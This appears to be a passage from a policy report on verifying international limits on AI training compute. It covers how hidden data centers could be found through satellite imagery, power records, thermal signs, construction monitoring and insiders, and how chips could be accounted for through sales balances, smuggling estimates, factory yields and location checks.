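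Further training of an existing model falls in between. Scher and colleagues propose banning it above a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s would reach in 29 days.

### Small violations that add up

Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin that halves the threshold at each split, so each of their four subgoals gets a quarter of the total. For a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, each subgoal gets 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is the work of about 800 H100s over 90 days, compared with about 3,200 for the full limit.

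This standard is hard to meet. In the earlier example of compute accounting, a verifier who assumed 40 percent utilization when the true figure was 50 percent missed 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That error, from one cluster of 10,000 chips in one month, is larger than the whole allowance for a subgoal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to distinguish small violations from noise using methods based on sampling and approximation. But only the sum of the four shares matters, so a verifier could give a larger share to the subgoal it measures least precisely and smaller shares to the others.

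The margin alone does not deal with ten hidden sites of 500 chips each, all of which fall under 2B. Even if the agreement treats them as one cluster, an inspector who searches one building at a time may dismiss each as too small. The IAEA faces a similar problem in "protracted diversion", where someone removes small amounts of material that add up to a significant quantity. Inspectors can look for it in the material balance, which shows many small losses as one large one.

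Splitting a violation into smaller ones can also raise the state's risk of being caught. If four small violations each have an independent 20 percent chance of discovery, the verifier has a 59 percent chance of finding at least one. But if the same weakness in the inspectors' methods conceals all four, the chances are not independent, and the chance of finding at least one could be close to 20 percent.

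## How could a hidden cluster be found?

Inspectors do not have the address of the state's eleventh site, where it keeps 10,000 undeclared chips. But such a site needs a lot of electricity, a way to get rid of heat, and people to build and run it. A verifier can look for signs of these from outside.

The strength of the physical signs depends mostly on how much power the site uses. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100, while Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. At those rates the eleventh site draws 10 to 12 megawatts.

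Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Microsoft's planned Fairwater data center will need 3.3 gigawatts for roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.66 kilowatts each. A 10-megawatt site full of such chips could do the work of about 15,000 H100s. So even if a search finds every site above 10 megawatts, the computing power that a smaller site can hold grows with each generation of chips.

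### Cooling equipment

AI chips are packed unusually close together so they can exchange data quickly. One Nvidia rack holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI explains that a building can't shed this much heat by blowing air out of its sides, so the cooling equipment has to go outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Such a building would give off 5 kilowatts of heat per square meter, roughly five times as much as midday sunlight provides.

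Satellites can photograph cooling equipment. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, look from above like blocks with a few large round fans. Air-cooled chillers look like long boxes with many small fans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), analysts can recognize the main features of a large data center if each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, but need sharper images to make out the fans on a chiller.

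Two other helpful features are a substation, which receives electricity from the grid, and a row of backup generators along the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalog of data centers uses the combination of all three features to distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

These are guidelines, because data centers vary. In China, substations are often inside a building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio includes weatherproof tents. Amazon's standard data center is a more serious problem for a verifier. It can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet it lacks the most useful sign, obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon isn't hiding anything. Epoch AI expects such designs to become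 less practical as chips get hotter.

Other buildings also have cooling towers, but most of those buildings are much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey that found towers at 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters and only 3 percent of smaller ones. A large group of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

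Once analysts have found a site, they can also estimate its size from the cooling:

power used by the computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI thinks four out of five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power, but an analyst who mistakes the type of cooling can be much further off. At the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team applied its cooling-tower model to units that turned out to be air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

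### Electricity

A utility's meters show how much electricity a customer uses and when. An office building uses much less at night than at noon, while a busy cluster draws nearly the same amount around the clock. A verifier with access to the utility's records could search them for large, nearly constant loads.

Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. A verifier can use meter readings to identify customers worth asking about, but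 can't tell from them what the electricity is used for.

The utility must also agree to share its records, and it may refuse if the government that controls it also owns the suspected cluster. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones give a closer view from better angles, but the state can bar them from its airspace.

Power records are still useful alongside photographs. A building that looks like an ordinary warehouse might use far more electricity than a warehouse should, and a photograph might show that a customer with suspiciously steady electricity use is a paper mill.

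### Heat and other emissions

Ordinary satellite photographs show cooling equipment but not whether it is running. Thermal cameras measure surface temperature, so in principle they could show whether a data center is running. The Federation of American Scientists lists walls, roofs, chillers and substations as places where heat might show. It also notes that HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details as small as 3.5 meters. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-meter building would cover about 160 pixels, while a 12-meter container would be three or four pixels long.

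Nobody has shown how well this would work in a search, and the Federation leaves the question to future research. One reason for doubt is that buildings in general look warm from space. Masley argues in a blog post criticizing a paper on data centers and land temperature that data centers show up as hot because they are buildings. A useful thermal image would have to show more heat than other buildings of the same kind give off, or heat in places where only a data center would have it.

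Compressors and fans also make noise and vibration, and computers give off weak radio signals. Sensors have to be near the site to detect these, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. Internet traffic is also a weak sign, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the cluster, with only an occasional download or upload to or from outside.

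### Construction

A data center is easiest to notice during construction. Workers clear land, lay foundations and raise a steel frame over several months, and each stage looks different from above. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of computers will stand, which lets analysts estimate their number. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 mission have a resolution of only about ten meters but are frequent enough to show when land clearing starts.

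An analyst can't tell from a cleared field what will be built there. In May 2024, the developer Khazna was planning a 100-megawatt data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, which it announced that October. An image of the site from May shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst with only that image would have had little reason to connect the site with AI.

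Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, so a verifier who checks twice a year would see several stages of the project. But xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, and construction that fast could start and finish between two checks.

A verifier can make up for some missed visits with old satellite images. Companies and space agencies keep these, and they are easier to get than new ones. If inspectors become suspicious of a building in 2028, they can look up what stood there in 2025 and trace its construction. Such images are one of the few kinds of evidence about a hidden site's past that its owner doesn't hold.

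### What searches have found so far

In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the sample included, or how often the program misidentified other buildings as data centers.

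Four misses are not many, since a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The perfect score on the larger sites is hard to judge without knowing how many there were. If there were only ten, a program that finds 75 percent of such sites would find all ten about 6 percent of the time.

The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. This gap matters because Scher and Thiergart's 5,000 H100s fall inside it, at 6 megawatts. The 3,200 H100s that could break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would need at least 3.2 megawatts, the bottom of the range.

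Epoch AI has run a much larger search, using people as well as pictures. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that in late 2025 the catalog covered 13 large sites in the United States, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of those delivered worldwide. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the catalog had grown to 86 sites with 44 percent of global AI compute. The latest estimate of that share is 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent.

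The team may not have looked for the rest, since it searches mainly for the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Its coverage roughly tripled in less than a year as the search widened, which suggests that the original 15 percent was limited more by the team's effort than by what is visible from space.

The 45 percent also doesn't measure a verifier's chance of finding a secret site. Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then uses satellite images and permits to work out the details. Owners were often advertising these sites. The sites are also enormous, with the first 13 averaging about 190,000 H100-equivalents, 19 times the size of the eleventh site in the example. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that many data centers below 100 megawatts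 could together hold a significant amount of compute.

While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park, the team came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers it hadn't known about. This is closer to what an inspector would have to do, though the team was already searching in an area with many data centers.

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite pictures in two detailed case studies. At Ajman, it compared them with Khazna's announcements. A press release of 21 April 2025 described the steel structures as complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation identified the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. A flight over the site in the spring of 2025 had already revealed 35 turbines,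 though xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

Both cases show that pictures can help check correctness by exposing a false statement about a known site. They provide much less evidence about checking completeness, because the author already knew where both sites were. The Federation concludes that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centers at unknown locations, even those of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automated detection as still "primarily conceptual".

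That is hard to reconcile with Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts. The difference in tasks probably explains it. Recognizing a data center in a picture of one is much easier than finding one among all the buildings in a country, and success on a small test of the first task doesn't show how well the program would do at the second.

### How detection falls off with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a verifier could see of clusters of four sizes if the owner did not try to hide the site. The power figures use their rate of 1 kilowatt per chip.

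| H100-equivalents | Power | Outdoor cooling | What else looks similar | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Few other buildings; some heavy industry on power records | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, crypto mines and large campuses on power records | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Much lower |
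| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings | Close to none from physical signs |

The drop below 10,000 occurs because conspicuous cooling towers are worth their cost only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller clusters use equipment that suppliers also sell to hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and needs the type of air-conditioning unit found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

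The exact figure of 10,000 is less certain than the general pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that it rests on Clymer's analysis alone. They take it as evidence that a site of that size can be detected, not as proof that smaller ones can't. A verifier might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

The table is fairly encouraging for an agreement that bans training above 10²⁷ FLOP, since breaking that limit within a year takes about 80,000 H100s. It is discouraging for the stricter limits, because a cluster of 320 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days using about as much power as a large supermarket or a mid-size hotel might.

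#### When the owner is trying to hide it

Deliberate concealment lowers every figure in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated. Clymer, Epoch AI and the Federation studied data centers that companies operate openly, so their results don't measure how often a search would find a site that a government wanted to keep secret.

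Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser judged in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that a state would be less likely to hide a cluster on the seabed than underground or in a disguised industrial site on land.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that if China started a year before an agreement, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 15,000 to 210,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025. The estimate is a judgment, and in *Additional research for Plan A* the group reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

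### The problem of false alarms

A program that searches a whole country will flag many innocent buildings, even if it rarely makes a mistake about any one of them. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less, and that 3 percent of them have cooling towers, as in the United States. That leaves 30,000 candidates. If the program wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent buildings, it produces

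30,000 × 0.01 = 300 false leads.

If exactly one of the candidates is a hidden cluster and the program has a 90 percent chance of flagging it, any particular building on the resulting list has only about a 0.3 percent chance of being the cluster. An inspector who demanded to see inside one of them would almost certainly find some other kind of facility, such as a laundry or a dairy.

A list of 300 leads is still short enough for analysts to check from their desks. At 20 minutes each, this takes 100 hours. Analysts can discard buildings whose towers are too small, look up what each business does, and check the electricity records. If this clears nine out of ten, inspectors have 30 buildings left to visit. Most cleared buildings can stay off the list until something about them changes, so the next search will be quicker.

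But every further test can also wrongly clear the building that holds the hidden cluster. If the first step and the desk review each have a 90 percent chance of keeping that building on the list, the chance that it stays on through both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The verifier can set the program to flag more buildings so that it misses fewer clusters, but then people have more buildings to review.

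Searching for small clusters would produce many more false leads. About 430,000 of the million buildings have ordinary air-conditioning units, and all of them are candidates for a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents. The same 1 percent error rate would give 4,300 false leads. The actual rate would probably be far higher, because the program would have nothing to recognize on the outside of the building.

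Clymer reports a perfect score for finding data centers above 10 megawatts, but no false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the score, because a program that flagged every building it saw would also find all of these data centers.

### What people can reveal

A satellite may show that a building gives off 10 megawatts of heat, but someone who worked there, such as the electrician who wired it, can say what is inside. A large site may have thousands of such people. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI points out that projects of this scale involve several organizations whose staff are hard to vet. After construction, technicians replace failed parts, guards watch the doors, and engineers use the chips and presumably discuss their work with one another.

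A whistleblower program is meant to help one of these people come forward. The person has to know that the site breaks an agreement, have a way to report it that the state doesn't control, and believe that the verifier can protect them and their family. Rewards or a promise of asylum might help. A state that wants to be believed could pass a law protecting citizens who report violations to the international inspectors, though citizens may doubt that the law would protect them in practice.

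Inspectors choose whom to interview, ask several people the same questions separately, and compare the answers with one another and with the records. A technician at a declared data center might inadvertently mention colleagues who transferred to an undeclared site. It is difficult to prepare dozens of people to tell the same false story about where they worked and what they installed.

Intelligence agencies can also use secret sources, intercepted messages and surveillance of purchases. Some proposals would monitor where AI researchers work, since a group of specialists who suddenly stop publishing or leave their employers may have joined a secret project. Intelligence has helped nuclear inspections, as it did with North Korea's two suspected waste sites. But an agency may refuse to explain how it knows something, to protect its source. Other governments then have to decide whether to trust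 a rival's claim, and the accused state can call it a fabrication.

All this evidence depends less on the size of the building than physical signs do. If a cluster shrinks from 10,000 chips to 100, its cooling towers disappear, but people still have to order the chips, install them and decide what to run, and any one of those people could reveal the site. However, Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less notice, so they leave fewer traces of this kind as well.

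A simple model shows how much the chance of a report depends on things nobody knows. If each person who knows about a site decides independently whether to report it, the chance of at least one report follows the same formula as random checks of a training record.

| People who know | If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
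| 3,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The chance that at least one of 300 people reports the cluster is 26 percent if one person in a thousand would speak up, and 95 percent if one in a hundred would. There is no good way to tell which rate is closer, and it surely differs between a country with a free press and one that punishes the relatives of defectors. People's decisions to report are also not independent, because the same threat can silence everyone at once. Most of the 3,000 workers on a building site may never learn what the building is for.

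No one can calculate from past cases how often insiders reveal secret sites, because some of the sites they never revealed are still secret and can't be counted. A verifier can reasonably say that a good whistleblower program raises the chance of finding a hidden cluster, but any specific percentage would be a guess.

Tips can also be wrong. A dismissed employee may want revenge, a paid informant may invent a site, and an honest witness may mistake an ordinary data center for a forbidden one. But checking one address is much easier than searching a country. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's team learned that some were in Madison County, the team looked through satellite pictures of the area. It found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

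## Can counting chips show that none are missing?

A verifier can count the AI chips that leave the factory and check where they went, instead of searching a whole country. Suppose sales records show that the state with the hidden eleventh site has bought 125,000 chips, sold 9,000 abroad and scrapped 6,000. It should have 110,000 left, but inspectors find only 100,000 at the ten declared sites. They know that 10,000 chips are missing, but not where to look for them.

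### Tracking chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should rely more on tracking chips than on looking for secret data centers. They think a government that already had the chips could probably hide many clusters of 5,000 chips each. The need for electricity would not stop it. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more, and one of them could power several such clusters.

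Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity goes to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large data center would spend most of their time in buildings irrelevant to the agreement, some of which house governments' classified networks. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

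The argument about wasted visits will weaken as AI takes up more of the world's data centers. The other two arguments seem sound, but a count only shows how many chips are missing, and someone still has to find them. Scher and Thiergart therefore also recommend monitoring data center construction. They think watching data centers may be enough on its own when nobody is trying very hard to cheat, as with companies under domestic regulation.

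### When nuclear accounts don't balance

Nuclear inspectors have long experience with this kind of bookkeeping. At an ordinary power reactor, the "material unaccounted for" in the yearly balance should be zero, because fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, it is almost never zero, because the plutonium is spread among tanks, pipes and waste, and operators have to estimate the amounts from volumes and samples.

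Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays the same. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 percent, that error is 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably notice is larger still. To keep the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, they have to ignore any gap smaller than about 1.65 standard errors. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing a real loss, the loss has to exceed that level by another 1.65 standard errors. The total is

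3.3 × 80 kilograms = 264 kilograms,

or 33 significant quantities.

Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant had a problem of this kind. In January 2003, Japanese officials reported that over about 25 years the plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected, out of nearly 7 tonnes. They attributed much of the gap to plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed, and later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, which is still more than seven significant quantities.

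Inspectors can count the chips at a single site exactly, as they do fuel assemblies. But the public figures for the whole world are analysts' estimates, based mostly on company accounts.

### A chip balance for the world

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimates to draw up a rough balance:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to Chinese owners as a group | 1.1 |
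| All other owners, known and unknown | 3.4 |

About 4.5 million chips, or 22 percent, have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The 20.2 million figure is given in "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world's total, which also implies a total of about 20 million.

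The unit matters because inspectors count physical chips, which differ in computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Epoch AI's latest figures, reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. A verifier would need a separate balance for each chip model, or a state could hide a thousand powerful chips by presenting a thousand weak ones.

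According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch found in April that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their numbers before the correction, the part without a named owner is 3.5 million, not 4.5 million.

Manufacturers have shipped many more chips since then. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have become about 40 million by October 2026.

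A 1 percent error in a total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, enough for twenty hidden sites like the eleventh. In a total of 40 million, it is 400,000. If 1 percent were the standard error of the smaller total, the same calculation as for the plutonium plant shows that a loss would have to reach about 660,000 H100-equivalents to be reliably detectable.

The real uncertainty is probably larger than 1 percent. In most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The interval for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of 1.4 million. Independent errors partly cancel when analysts add the estimates, but shared errors, such as a wrong assumption about prices, do not.

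### How an owner is traced

Epoch AI estimates who owns these chips, so "traced" is too strong a word. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, which give Microsoft about 21 percent of the total, and checks the result against what the companies spend on equipment. It then raises the large customers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent because they probably pay less per chip.

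Estimating chip counts from revenue is a reasonable way to study an industry, and for some companies there is better evidence. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 of them at the end of 2024. But revenue can't show whether a buyer kept the chips it bought. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips credited to the largest customers went to smugglers.

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover the chips' location, and American companies often build data centers abroad. The owner also may not be the user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

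At any moment, many sold chips are also not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, if chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The other 4 million would have been in server factories or warehouses, on trucks, or waiting for a building to be ready. That is nearly as many as have no named owner. A state with a hidden cluster could claim that the missing chips were still in transit, and inspectors would need delivery records to show otherwise.

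Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, offers a real example of a chip balance on a smaller scale. Press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put its imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the roughly 50,000 others may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it. An inspector could use this balance to decide which company to question and how many chips to ask about, but could expect little more from it.

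### Old chips and new chips

A verifier has to find the chips that already exist when an agreement begins, but can follow new ones from the factory.

For the old chips, owners would declare what they have, and the verifier would compare the declarations with sales records. Scher and Thiergart want governments to make this easier by starting early. They suggest tracking resales of advanced chips, and offering tax breaks or cheap shared computing so that universities and small companies put their chips in large data centers. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If an agreement started a year later, verifiers would therefore have more than twice as much old computing power to find.

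Chips wear out, usually after several years, so a gap in the opening inventory slowly becomes less important. How quickly this happens depends on how fast the chips fail compared with how fast the amount of compute that matters falls.

For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Their system would forbid transfers to anyone outside it by default and require any factory that inspectors could not track to stop production. The narrow supply chain makes this more practical. TSMC dominates both processor manufacturing and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

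Inspectors could use one supplier's records to check another's. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered 6.6 million stacks, enough for 1.1 million chips. If the packaging plant reports only 1 million chips, someone has to explain what happened to the other 600,000 stacks. Spare parts and spoiled chips might account for some of them. A manufacturer that wanted to hide production would have to falsify its own records and get its suppliers to falsify theirs.

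Customs records are another independent source. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most leave a record when they are exported, and Epoch AI's latest estimates rely on this. 何 reports that these records indicate the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

### What China's own factories change

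Chips that a country both makes and uses do not appear in other countries' customs records. China is the main example. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

Huawei's output is still small by world standards. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping export controls, considers a scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even in that scenario, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

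The falling percentages are less reassuring to a verifier than to someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, because Huawei's chip production rises fivefold in the same scenario. If an agreement sets a fixed limit, the verifier cares about how many of those chips could go missing, which Nvidia's growth doesn't affect.

Counting the output of these factories is also harder, because much of what they make doesn't work. A factory's output is

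working chips = chips started × yield,

where yield is the share that pass testing. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a market commentary, relays an estimate from September 2026 that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has a yield of 26 percent on its 7-nanometer process, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Suppose inspectors know that a factory started 4 million chips. At a yield of 26 percent it has 1.04 million working ones, but at 30 percent it has 1.2 million. If the factory reports the lower yield, it can keep 160,000 chips off the books. At a factory with a yield of 90 percent, an error of four percentage points would change the output by only about 4 percent, compared with 15 percent here.

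Inspectors would therefore have to be inside the factory to check that rejected chips are faulty and watch workers destroy them. They might also check chip counts against the memory supply, since memory currently limits Huawei's production. But that check depends on foreign suppliers, and Heffernan reports that the Chinese company CXMT has begun making small quantities of an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. If China eventually makes every part itself, the verifier will have only Chinese records to compare with one another.

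For now, false production figures from a known factory seem a bigger worry than a completely secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a secret factory could become feasible if agreements have to cover simpler chips, but that it would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The scale of smuggling is some evidence of how many chips can go unaccounted for while a government is trying to control them.

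Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent confidence interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. It combined two methods, one for chips leaving legitimate channels and one for chips on sale in China.

To estimate how many chips left legitimate channels, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly 90% of that. Epoch AI lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

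The second adjustment is largely guesswork. The team's central assumption is that about 25 percent of smuggling becomes known, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases arrived, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and about 190,000 at 80 percent.

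To estimate the number of chips on sale in China, the team multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, then added some for buyers who don't use the open market. This builds on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

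| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, chips leaving legitimate channels | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, chips on sale in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
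| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates overlap, but they aren't independent. Zakaria, an analyst for the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI based part of its model on the same work.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz interprets the difference as a possible sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Two governments rarely record trade identically, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by routine errors.

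China could declare smuggled chips under an international agreement, since smuggling them broke American export rules and not the agreement. But a full account of where the chips came from would expose the suppliers. South Africa withheld some uranium shipping documents for the same reason.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would replace the estimates with a list of each chip's identifier, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one, but only three include inspections of chip factories. A registry is itself a declaration, and it is incomplete if a factory leaves chips off it. Without access to the factories, the verifier has to trust the manufacturers' production figures.

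Inspectors could keep the registry up to date by visiting data centers and installing cameras, or chips could report their own locations. In the second approach, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 kilometers × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away, so it can't be in China. A cheater can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the speed of the signal limits how soon the reply can arrive.

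Each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could answer for the chip from another place, so the chips would probably need better protection against tampering. Existing chips might need a second processor to do the signing. Because the method reveals only a chip's rough location, it is easier for a state to accept, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in.

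The chips that stop replying matter most for checking whether a declaration is complete. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off, in storage or part of a hidden cluster. Inspectors would still need to visit and ask the owner to produce it, but they would know which chips to ask for.

American interest in location checks comes mainly from export controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that policymakers increasingly see these checks as a good way to detect smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring them for restricted chips.

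A new export rule may also create a small part of a registry. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the US Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November 2026, requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The rule also requires a license to supply data centers abroad that give Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. Even if it does, the information will go to one government, and a rival may not accept it as evidence.

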